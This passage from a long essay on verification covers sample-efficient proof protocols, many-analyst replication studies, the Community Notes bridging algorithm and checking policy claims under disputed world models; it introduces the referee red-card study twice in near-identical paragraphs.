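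Checking a claim is harder without a list. With a list, the prover can provide a complete copy of the data, and the verifier can check a few random positions to confirm that the copy is nearly right, then work out almost anything from it. A comparison audit works roughly this way. With only random draws, Chiesa and Gur's general method for checking a complete description takes on the order of √n draws, and for some claims no method does better.

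Other claims are much easier to check. Suppose a ministry says its payments went to at most 500,000 of a million addresses. It can provide a list of at most 500,000 addresses as a certificate. The verifier draws some payments at random and rejects the claim if any went to an address not on the list. If at least 10% of the payments would fall outside any list of that length, 29 draws expose the false claim with 95% probability. Without the list, the verifier would need a number of draws almost proportional to the number of addresses.

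The list is very long, however, and Chiesa and Gur prove a trade-off between the certificate's length and the number of draws. If the certificate is p bits long and the verifier uses s draws, then p × s must be at least the number of draws needed without a certificate, ignoring constant factors. This means a one-page letter from the ministry can't replace a large sample. If p × s were smaller, a verifier working alone could get by with fewer draws than the minimum by trying every possible certificate on one set of draws.

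A verifier can do much better by asking questions than by reading a written certificate, if it keeps its coin tosses secret. Suppose a city numbers its million houses in one sequence, and its inspectorate claims never to inspect two neighbouring houses. The verifier draws a random inspection and tosses a coin. It adds one to the house number on heads and leaves it unchanged on tails, then sends the result to the inspectorate and asks for the original number. If the claim is true, only one of the two possible houses is ever inspected, so the inspectorate can always answer correctly. If many inspections involve neighbours, it has to guess on those and will soon get one wrong. An inspectorate that could see the coin would always know the answer, even if its claim were false. Chiesa and Gur show that this protocol needs only a constant number of draws, whereas a verifier without a prover needs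 roughly √n or more for n houses.

### Confirming that a lottery is fair

A tax office says it is equally likely to audit any of a million taxpayers. The verifier can draw random audits and see the taxpayer number for each. Suppose the office actually never audits half of the taxpayers, and the numbers of those it skips follow no visible pattern.

In a small sample, only repeated numbers could reveal the rigging. A hundred draws form 4,950 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in a million if the lottery is fair and one in 500,000 if it is rigged. Either way, the chance of seeing no repeats is about 99%, so the sample is of little use for telling the two lotteries apart. With 1,000 draws, the expected number of repeats is 0.5 for the fair lottery and 1 for the rigged one. With 3,000 draws, it is 4.5 and 9. In general, testing whether a distribution is uniform over k categories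 takes on the order of √k draws, or about 1,000 for a million categories. The constant factor depends on how much unevenness the test has to detect.

A verifier with a specific suspicion would need far fewer draws than one looking for unevenness without knowing where it is. If the verifier suspected that the office was sparing members of the governing party, a few dozen draws would show whether they were missing.

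Chiesa and Gur show that the tax office can't help, even though it has all the records. Suppose a protocol let an honest office prove the lottery fair using only 100 draws. If the lottery is fair, the honest office's answers depend only on what a fair lottery looks like. The verifier already knows that, so it can write the answers itself and run the whole protocol alone.

A fair lottery would still pass, because the verifier's answers are the ones an honest office would give. A badly rigged lottery would still fail, because soundness holds against any answers, including the verifier's own. The verifier would therefore have a test for uniformity that uses 100 draws and no prover, which is impossible for a million categories. Chiesa and Gur make this argument for written proofs. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, note that the argument also covers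 interactive proofs, and that adding provers who know the same distribution doesn't help.

The limit applies to a verifier that can only draw past audits. If the office ran its lottery in public with dice and a shared seed, as Merced did, observers could check the procedure directly. A verifier could also ask for a random audit from a group it chooses, such as a single postcode. For this kind of access, *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) cites Biswas and colleagues as reducing the number of draws to a power of the logarithm of the number of categories.

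Provers are also more useful for some other claims. According to Du and colleagues, estimating how many categories occur, or how far a distribution is from uniform, takes nearly k draws without a prover, but about √k are enough with one, again ignoring logarithms.

### Confirming that it is unfair

Suppose a whistleblower has the complete audit records and says that the lottery is far from even. Canonne and colleagues show that a verifier can confirm this with the same number of draws, however many taxpayers there are. One round of their basic protocol goes as follows.

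1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret.
2. On heads, it draws a real audit and notes the taxpayer number. On tails, it picks one of the million numbers evenly.
3. It sends the number to the whistleblower without saying where it came from.
4. The whistleblower guesses "real" or "random", and passes the round if the guess is right.

The whistleblower's best strategy is to say "real" whenever the number comes up in audits at least as often as it would in a fair lottery. If the office spares half of the taxpayers, the whistleblower says "real" for everyone in the other half. This is correct for every real audit and wrong for half of the random numbers, so the whistleblower passes 75% of the rounds.

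If d is the distance between the actual lottery and a fair one, this strategy succeeds with probability 1/2 + d/2. A liar can't do better, because any guessing strategy amounts to choosing which set of numbers to call "real", and d is by definition the largest difference between the probabilities the two lotteries give to any set. If the lottery is fair, d is zero and the whistleblower is right half the time.

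Repeating the round separates the two cases. Suppose the verifier runs 100 rounds and accepts if at least 63 guesses are right. A whistleblower facing a fair lottery passes less than 1% of the time, and an honest one facing the rigged lottery fails less than 1% of the time. The verifier uses at most 100 real audits, even with a billion taxpayers. The threshold matters more when the lottery is only slightly uneven. If d is 0.1, a liar can guess right 55% of the time and pass the test about 7% of the time, so the verifier has to decide beforehand how much unevenness counts as rigged.

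The argument that ruled out a proof of fairness that needs few draws doesn't apply to proofs of unfairness. A verifier can work out what an honest prover would say about a fair lottery because there is only one. But there are countless unfair lotteries, and the verifier doesn't know which it is facing, so it can't write the whistleblower's answers itself. Without a prover, confirming unfairness while tolerating slight unevenness takes on the order of k/log k draws for k taxpayers, or tens of thousands of draws for a million taxpayers.

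The two claims also differ in logical form. The lottery is unfair if some group of taxpayers has the wrong share of audits. The whistleblower could list that group, and the verifier could check its share with a few dozen draws. The lottery is fair only if every group has the right share, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups. The protocol still improves on listing the group, because in each round the verifier sends only a number of about 20 bits and gets one bit back.

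It also reveals much less, because when the whistleblower guesses correctly, the verifier learns only how its own coin landed, which it already knew. Canonne and colleagues develop this into a formal guarantee, using a more complicated way of combining draws than plain repetition. They are mainly interested in data markets, where a seller wants to show that a dataset is more than noise without revealing it. They also have a version for confirming that two datasets are very different, using two provers who each know only one of the datasets.

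The whistleblower sees some of the verifier's records, though, which could be a problem if they are tax files. Du and colleagues find that secret coins no longer help in one-round protocols if the verifier must also protect its sample under a strict enough privacy requirement.

For societal claims, the asymmetry favours an informed accuser. A whistleblower who knows whom the office spares can prove it with 100 draws, while an office that treats everyone equally would need far more draws from its past audits to clear itself. The honest bank that couldn't prove it had pooled its loans at random was in a similar position. An accuser's failure to prove unequal treatment is also weak evidence of fairness, because the accuser may not know where to look.

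### Checking a trained model

The same question arises in machine learning, since a company that trains a model may have far more data than anyone who wants to check the model. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) builds on work by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, who asked whether a verifier could check the result of learning with far fewer resources than repeating the learning would take.

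Suppose an employment office has a model that uses 200 yes-or-no facts about an applicant to predict whether they will find work within six months. The office claims that the model is wrong for 8% of applicants. This is easy to check without a prover, because a random sample of about 700 applicants with known outcomes is enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. The office might also claim that no model of the same kind would do much better, but testing its own model can't establish this, because the claim is about every alternative.

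Goldwasser and colleagues' definition covers this second claim. With high probability, the verifier must either reject or end up with a model whose error is close to the lowest that any model of the given kind can achieve, even if the prover is dishonest.

One of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols finds the strongest parity patterns in the data, which depend on whether an odd number of certain facts are true. The number of examples it needs grows with the total number of facts. Gur and colleagues remove this growth. They also give a protocol for models that use only a few of the available facts. If the model uses five facts, the verifier needs a constant times 2⁵ = 32 examples, whether there are 200 facts to choose from or 2,000.

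These protocols require conditions that an employment office could not provide. Every combination of facts has to be equally likely, so students who draw a pension would be as common as students who don't. The prover also has to be able to get the outcome for any combination it chooses, including ones that no applicant has. Gur and colleagues have another protocol that uses a constant number of labelled examples and works for any distribution and any class of yes-or-no functions, but an honest prover may need unlimited computing power. They consider the problem trivial if the prover can be that powerful.

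### What sampling cannot reach

A random sample supports conclusions only about the population it comes from. Suppose the ministry with the job-training programme can reach 60% of its former participants, and 70% of those have found work. If only 40% of the others have, the true figure for the whole programme is 58%. Calling more of the people it can reach would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. Without knowing anything about the people who can't be reached, an auditor can say only that between 42% and 82% of all participants found work. A prover who can influence which people are easy to reach can therefore bias the result in their own favour. The population can also change over time, so a model that did well on last year's applicants may do badly after a factory closes.

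A policy that nobody has tried has no population to sample. Northland can sample restaurants that pay $12 an hour, but none that operate under an $18 minimum. It could introduce the higher minimum in randomly chosen counties, then compare a sample of restaurants there with a sample from the other counties. Applying the result to the whole state would still require causal assumptions that the samples can't test.

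Even if the population exists and the experiment is possible in principle, the effect may be too small to detect in practice. The physicist Alvin Weinberg gave an example in his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*. Experiments with large doses suggested that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by 0.5%. This mattered for public policy because standards at the time treated a yearly dose close to 150 millirems as acceptable for the population. Weinberg reported that confirming such an increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million at the 60% level.

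Weinberg called questions like this trans-scientific, because they are questions of fact that can be asked of science but that it can't answer. The experiment needs so many mice because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many animals. About a million mice would be enough to detect the 50% rise in the mutation rate expected at a dose a hundred times higher. But applying that result to 150 millirems requires assuming that the effect stays proportional to the dose at low doses, which is what the experiment with 8 billion mice would have tested.

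## What happens when people do not agree on the verifier

A toxicologist who assumes that mutations stay proportional to dose would accept an experiment with a million mice as evidence about the effect of 150 millirems. A colleague who doubts that assumption would reject the claim despite seeing the same results. More mice wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they apply different verifiers. The definition of NP has a single verifier V. For this kind of dispute, we have to replace V with a set of verifiers, V₁ to Vₘ, each of which some people accept and others don't.

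When people do not agree on the verifier, "verified" has several meanings. Suppose three economists check the claim that Northland's $12 minimum wage eliminated at least 2,000 restaurant jobs. The first compares Northland with Eastland, finds a shortfall of 6,000 jobs and accepts the claim. The second compares Northland with Westland, finds a gain of 4,000 and rejects it. The third averages the two neighbours' growth rates, finds a shortfall of 1,000 and also rejects it. The employers' association can truthfully say that an economist verified the claim, and the unions that most of the three rejected it.

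### All, most or any

Suppose three verifiers each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three accept a true claim with probability 0.8³ = 51.2% and a false one with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. A majority accepts a true claim with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% and a false one with probability 10.4%. At least one verifier accepts a true claim with probability 99.2% and a false one with probability 48.8%.

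Requiring unanimity improves soundness but reduces completeness, and accepting a claim if any verifier is convinced does the opposite. Only the majority rule improves on a single verifier in both. If half of all claims are true, then 98.5% of those that pass unanimously are true, compared with 89.6% of those that pass by majority and 67% of those that convince at least one verifier. The majority rule also becomes more accurate quickly as verifiers are added. With 15 independent verifiers of the same quality, the majority is right 99.6% of the time.

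Independence is hard to achieve, though, because checkers often share teachers, textbooks and datasets. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, several epidemiologists analysed the same data, and the only two who chose a particular kind of regression worked at the same institute.

Suppose that on half of the claims, all three verifiers follow the same textbook rule, which is right 80% of the time, and so give the same verdict. On the other half they judge independently, as before. Each verifier still accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal that they share errors.

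| Who must accept | True claims accepted, independent | False claims accepted, independent | True claims accepted, shared rule on half | False claims accepted, shared rule on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 65.6% | 10.4% |
| At least two | 89.6% | 10.4% | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| At least one | 99.2% | 48.8% | 89.6% | 34.4% |

This shared rule does the most damage when verifiers must be unanimous, because 13 times as many false claims now get through. Adding verifiers barely helps, since the majority of a million verifiers who share the rule is right 90% of the time, about as often as the majority of three independent ones.

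Researchers can make a similar mistake when they average several teams' estimates from one dataset. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) explains that the standard methods treat each team's estimate as new data, so they understate the uncertainty of the average.

### Many analysts with the same data

Researchers usually measure how much competent checkers differ by giving them all the same data. In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.

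Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine didn't. If we treat each team as a verifier, the claim passes under majority rule but fails if all the teams must agree. Silberzahn and colleagues could not readily explain the differences by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or peer ratings of their methods.

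Critics replied that the teams were answering different questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* summarises a reanalysis in which sociologists identified four readings of the research question. Some teams compared the raw rates of red cards. Most asked whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, which means adjusting for factors such as position. The sociologists chose the latter reading and ran 486 regressions, covering every combination of choices they considered reasonable. The standard deviation of the odds ratios fell from 0.45 to 0.06, and every estimate was above 1.

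Much of the spread therefore came from a vague claim, which careful encoding can fix. But only 68% of the 486 estimates were statistically significant, almost the same share as among the original teams, so verifiers who required a significant result would still have split about two to one. The sociologists also calculated that a modest unmeasured difference between players, such as minutes on the field, could explain the whole effect. If so, all 486 regressions have the same error, because nobody had collected the data needed to correct it.

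A larger study had a vaguer question. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) gave 73 teams survey data and immigration figures for 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

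Of the 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and judged that it couldn't be tested with the data in 12.

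The organisers then tried to predict the estimates from 107 recorded decisions and characteristics of the teams, but 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. Teams also drew different conclusions from similar estimates. The share of a team's own estimates that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thought these results were less alarming than they looked. The survey asked about six areas of policy, and the teams could combine them with several measures of immigration, so they were testing several hypotheses. Most estimates were close to zero, which agrees with the published study that the teams had first reproduced. That study's own 174 estimates varied about as widely. Much of the variation in the teams' estimates was also between models by the same team. *Heterogeneity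 in effect size estimates*, a review of research in this area, left out the multi-team study for the related reason that it wasn't clear which estimate to take from each team.

Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that differences between teams still made up 11.2% of the variance, and that the teams' conclusions clearly disagreed. They conceded that nobody yet knows how much a sharper hypothesis would help. Engzell's points weaken the 95.2% figure as evidence that researchers disagree. But the split of 54, 23 and 12 matters more to a reader who wants a verdict, and it remains even if a vague hypothesis caused it.

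Both studies may exaggerate how often checkers disagree, because their organisers picked contentious or complicated questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) avoids this problem by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts tested the same claim from each study. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion. Only about a third came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size.

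A second checker will therefore usually confirm a published claim, but often not the size of the effect it reports. If each of five analysts independently had a 74% chance of confirming a claim, all five would confirm it only 22% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some claims are more robust than others and analysts checking those would tend to agree.

### Do analysts find what they hope to find?

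Verifiers who make random errors are easier to deal with than those who favour their own side. The researchers in the immigration study had said beforehand whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau (2026) used these answers in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* to classify 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration.

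The two groups' average estimates hardly differed, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the others. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, the gap grew to 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. Five design choices accounted for 68% of this gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of foreign-born residents or by yearly net arrivals.

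Breznau was also an author of the 2022 paper, which found no such effect. The new paper explains that the earlier analysis held the design choices constant, which hides any influence ideology has on the results through those choices.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reran the analysis and attributed the effect partly to how disciplines were coded. A team that is alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. They said this had effectively removed four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect was no longer significant once those teams were included. Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their own conclusions needed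 no correction.

Each side had tested its result for robustness, but counting versions of an analysis doesn't settle a disagreement when each side chooses which versions to count. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88.2% of them, at the 10% significance level. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, the original and two close variants.

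For now, the evidence for ideological bias is weak. Nine anti-immigration teams are very few, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, and the effect is large only after they adjust for disciplines. They have a reason to adjust, since disciplines differ in both politics and methods, but that doesn't determine which way of coding the disciplines is right.

### Planning problems without a final test

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that disagreement over verifiers is inherent in planning. They called planning problems "wicked", unlike "tame" problems such as solving an equation, where any qualified person can check a proposed answer against accepted criteria. A plan for a freeway has no such criteria. Many parties are entitled to judge it, they have different values, and none has the authority to impose a rule for deciding who is right.

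People who disagree on the verifier can't settle the matter by waiting for a plan's results. The consequences continue indefinitely, and later ones may outweigh all those seen so far. A city can't build a freeway as a trial either, because demolishing it wouldn't bring back the neighbourhood it replaced.

Let B(t) be the balance of a plan's good and bad effects up to year t. "The plan was worth it in the long run" then means that B(t) stays positive after some year. No finite record can confirm this, since the balance may still turn negative, or refute it, since a negative balance may still recover. Unlike a claim in NP, which has a certificate when it is true, this claim has no finite certificate whether it is true or false.

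But many claims can still be verified despite this argument. "The freeway shortened the average commute by five minutes in its first two years" specifies a measure and a period, so later events cannot make it false. A deadline also makes the overall balance easier to verify, because whether B(20) is positive has an answer after twenty years, provided the parties agree on how to calculate B.

People who don't agree on a verifier can still each apply their own. With Eastland as the comparison, an employers' verifier that counts jobs rejects Northland's wage rise, because the state has 198,000 restaurant jobs instead of 204,000. A union's verifier that counts total pay accepts it. Assuming everyone in those jobs earns the minimum and works the same hours, total pay per hour is $2.376 million instead of $2.04 million, 16% more. Each side can check the other's arithmetic and agree with it.

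Rittel and Webber's argument rules out a single verdict that everyone has to accept, because combining the two results requires somebody to choose how much a job counts against a raise. The parties could require unanimity instead of choosing weights, but then any of them could block every plan, and someone would still have to decide who counts as a party.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

People who disagree about a claim can sometimes still agree on a verifier for it. In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, researchers with opposing views design a test together and write down what each outcome would mean before they see the results. They often bring in a neutral colleague as referee. Agreeing in advance keeps either side from changing the claim to suit the results, and makes it embarrassing for the loser to call the test a bad one.

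Kahneman did something similar with one of his own findings. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) found that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth. The older survey's questions were too easy for happy people to answer positively, so its results mainly reflected changes among unhappy people.

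Here both sides turned out to be partly right, which must have made it easier to agree. A collaboration on theories of consciousness, which published its main results in 2025, went less smoothly. Supporters of two rival theories committed to predictions in advance, and the team tested them on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp abandoned its theory. This may have been reasonable, because the predictions also depended on assumptions about the brain and the measurements, which supporters could question first.

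An agreement also binds only the people who made it. If an employers' association and a union agree to use the average of Eastland and Westland, a small restaurant owner who had no say can still object. And the method can't correct a mistake that both sides share. Opponents may find it easier to agree on judges than on a test. The two sides of a debate over the origins of COVID-19, for example, accepted its judges beforehand.

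### The bridging rule of Community Notes

An adversarial collaboration takes months and needs two willing opponents. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, has to judge posts within hours using volunteers who never meet. Some volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note. According to *Community Notes by X*, the algorithm records "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

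With a simple average of these ratings, whichever camp had more raters would decide. The bridging rule rewards notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It models the rating that user u gives to note n as follows, in the notation of *Understanding Birdwatch*, which uses the system's original name:

rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes in general. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive if both are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints would predict.

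The algorithm adjusts all of these numbers until the predicted ratings are close to the real ones, so the scale is whatever best explains who disagrees with whom. Nobody labels the users as left-wing or right-wing. The algorithm also penalises large numbers, and iₙ more heavily than the viewpoint terms, so a note gets credit for broad appeal only if viewpoints can't explain its ratings. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reports in *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) that X shows a note if its score is above 0.40.

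Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the scale and 10 are at −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. The 90 rate note A helpful and the 10 rate it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.9. This fits iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Note B averages 0.8 in each group, which fits iₙ = 0.6 and fₙ = 0. If we ignore the penalties, X would show B but not A, even though A has the higher average.

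Requiring agreement from raters on both sides is a sensible response to shared bias. Suppose raters accept 90% of true notes and 60% of false ones when a note suits their side, but only 50% and 10% when it doesn't. If raters judge independently, two from the side that a false note suits would both accept it 36% of the time, but a pair with one rater from each side would accept it only 6% of the time. However, the mixed pair would accept only 45% of true notes.

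The real system seems to have the same strengths and weaknesses. *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination* (Allen et al., 2024) judged 97.5% of 205 published notes entirely accurate. But roughly nine in ten proposed notes never reach the threshold, and a true note that one side dislikes may stay hidden for good. Such notes are probably most common on divisive subjects, where readers most need a verifier that both sides accept.

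The notes that do appear are often late. Researchers who compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't found that a note cut later reposts by nearly half. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about a tenth, because most reposts came before the note appeared. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also criticises the delay. It says that X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025. Meta now runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Community Notes* page says the system uses people's ratings as one sign of whether their views differ.

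The rule can also give the wrong result when it works as intended. If both camps believe the same falsehood, a note repeating it will score well. Raters who disagree about American politics may share a bias about a foreign war, and the algorithm would count their agreement as agreement between opposing sides. An organised group could also rate unimportant notes the way its opponents do, so that the algorithm groups its members with those opponents, and then use their votes to support the note it cares about.

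### Who verifies the verifier?

X publishes its code and its ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation and confirm that a note scored above 0.40. This shows that X followed its rule, but not that the rule favours true notes. To test whether it does, someone has to check a sample of notes by other means, as Allen and colleagues did, and a sceptic can then ask who checked their work. If every verifier needed another verifier before anyone could rely on it, nobody could verify anything.

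The dispute over immigration researchers shows how each check can prompt another. Seventy-three teams tested a hypothesis, two researchers checked the teams for bias, two others checked that analysis, and the first two then reviewed the second pair's work.

Adding further checks used to take a lot of labor. A finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). Language models are greatly reducing the labor required. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes generating large numbers of AI analysts by varying the model and the wording of its instructions.

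More checks don't necessarily bring agreement, though. *When AI Analysts Disagree* tested the robustness of ten papers. In every case, the analysis that overturned a conclusion passed a separate validation step, so the second check gave no reason to prefer the original. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts identified 55 findings that other analytical choices might affect, but 41 were flagged by only one analyst, so requiring two to agree would have left 14.

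A co-author with medical expertise then examined ten of the more serious cases. Five of them came from one of the two AI methods. Two of those five proposed alternatives that would have changed the paper's conclusions but were probably less defensible than the original choices, and the other three only qualified the conclusions slightly. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an "any" rule for criticism produces many false alarms, just as an "any" rule for claims accepts many false claims.

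In computing, the regress of checking each verifier with another usually ends because the verifier is much simpler than what it checks. For example, a program that checks whether a list is sorted is short enough for a sceptic to read in full. Verifiers for claims about society are rarely this simple, since judging whether a regression model suits the question takes about as much expertise as choosing one.

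Institutions often have rules that keep disputes over the verifier from continuing indefinitely. A supreme court's decision is final because no higher court exists, and an election has a deadline for recounts. These rules end the dispute whether or not the verdict is right, but they can be worth having when people need to act.

Without such a rule, it makes sense to stop when another check costs more than it would save on average. If a new review of the wage study costs $50,000 and has one chance in a thousand of preventing a $10 million mistake, it is worth only $10,000. The first extra check is usually the most valuable. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* says that one or a few additional analysts are often enough to find out whether a conclusion is robust, but that measuring how much analyses vary takes many more.

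One can also test a verifier on cases with known answers. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) points out that the football study can't show which teams were right, because nobody knows the true effect, and recommends designs that build in a known truth. For the minimum wage, one could simulate payroll records in which the increase eliminates exactly 3,000 jobs and see which economists recover that number. An economist who gets 90 of 100 such cases right probably has a true accuracy between 83% and 94% on cases of that kind. But real cases may be different. Whoever writes the simulation has to decide how employers respond to a higher wage, which may be exactly what the economists disagree about.

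## Claims that can be checked only with a disputed model of the world

Two economists can agree on the data, the arithmetic and what would count as success, yet reach opposite verdicts on a policy because they disagree about how people will respond to it. Treating them as one verifier that consults two models isolates the answer they disagree about, so it is often more useful than treating them as two verifiers, like the economists who chose Eastland and Westland.

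### One verifier, two oracles

Suppose Northland wants to mail every household a free kit for sealing draughty windows. The kits cost $100 million in total. Heating bills would fall by $250 million if every household installed its kit, and so by $250e million if a share e of them did. The net gain, in millions of dollars, is 250e − 100.

The state's evidence is a pilot in ten towns of equal size, where half of the households installed the kit. We can write the check as Vᴼ(x, w), where x is the claim that mailing the kits would save more than it costs, w is the pilot report, and O is an oracle that stands for the world model. V queries O for e, the share of all households in the state that would install a kit, given the report. V then computes 250e − 100 and accepts the claim if the result is positive.

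Model A assumes that the whole state will match the pilot, so e is 0.5 and the state gains 25. Model B assumes that 70% of households install the kit in towns with an energy-advice office, and 20% elsewhere. Six of the ten pilot towns have an office, so B also gives 50% for the pilot. But only a fifth of the state's households live in such towns, so B predicts 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% for the state, which loses 25. Vᴬ accepts the claim and Vᴮ rejects it, even though the claim, the certificate and the verifier are the same.

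The kits break even at e = 0.4, which anyone can check in a minute. A supporter can agree that the kits lose money if B is right, since the dispute is only about the value of e.

### Checking the calculation without checking the model

Real models can involve millions of steps, but checking the calculation is usually easier than validating the model. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that one can verify the code and the numerical solution with high confidence. They see validation of the mathematical model as the main bottleneck.

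Checking becomes harder if the calculation consults a black box, or oracle, thousands of times and the verifier can ask it only a few questions. Interactive proofs for PSPACE don't help in general, because they need the whole calculation written out, and nobody can write out an oracle's inner workings. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover works efficiently for every calculation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle being correct, the verifier has to check every answer.

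Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose Northland describes 1,000 typical households to an expert, who says that 500 of them would install the kit. To bring e down to 0.4, 100 of the answers would have to change. If the state misreported at least that many, asking the expert again about 29 randomly chosen households would reveal a misreported answer with 95% probability. Ballot audits use the same reasoning. Chen and colleagues need a more elaborate protocol when later questions depend on earlier answers, but their verifier still makes far fewer queries than the calculation.

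The spot checks show only that the state reported the expert's answers correctly. If the expert is too optimistic about households in general, all 29 answers will match and a false claim will pass. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which reduces random errors but not shared ones. Debate has the same problem when the judge serves as the oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) leaves open which computations debate can verify if the oracle makes errors.

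### Conditional, robust and weighted claims

If nobody can settle which model is right, the state can make a claim that depends less on the answer. The simplest kind is conditional, such as "the kits pay for themselves if more than 40% of households install them". Checking this claim doesn't require predicting e, and supporters of both models can accept it. It also narrows the dispute, because people who expect 50% of households to install the kits and people who expect 90% would both conclude that the kits pay for themselves.

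But a conditional claim isn't enough for Northland to decide whether to mail the kits. It can also become too long to be useful. If the saving from full installation is also uncertain, the claim has to include a threshold for each possible saving, such as 50% for $200 million and 33% for $300 million. With 30 uncertain yes-or-no assumptions, the full condition could be a table with a billion rows.

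A robust claim is a claim that a policy succeeds under every model in a stated set. Mailing kits to everyone fails this test, because it loses money under B. Mailing them only to towns with an advice office succeeds under both A and B. This would cost $20 million, and it would save $50 million if every household there installed the kit. Under A, half of those households install it, so the state gains $5 million, and under B, 70% do, so it gains $15 million.

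| Policy | Gain under A | Gain under B | Worst case | Average if A has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail to everyone | 25 | −25 | −25 | 5 |
| Mail only to towns with an office | 5 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Mail nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller mailing is safer, but the state gives up $20 million if A is right. The smaller mailing is also robust only for these two models. If the kits save half as much heat as expected, it loses $7.5 million with A's response rate and $2.5 million with B's. An opponent who may add any model to the set can therefore block almost any policy. The parties still have to agree on which models to include, but this is easier than agreeing on which one is right, because each model only has to be plausible.

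A weighted claim gives each model a probability. If A has probability p, mailing to everyone gains 50p − 25 on average, and the smaller mailing gains 15 − 10p. Mailing to everyone has a positive average gain if p is above 1/2, but it beats the smaller mailing only if p is above 2/3. If p is 60%, the state could truthfully claim that mailing to everyone is worth the money, even though the smaller mailing would gain almost twice as much on average.

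Weighted claims yield an answer even when no policy is safe under every model. But people who disagree about the models will probably disagree about p too, and Northland has no long record of similar mailings from which to estimate it.

### How many models does "every model" mean?

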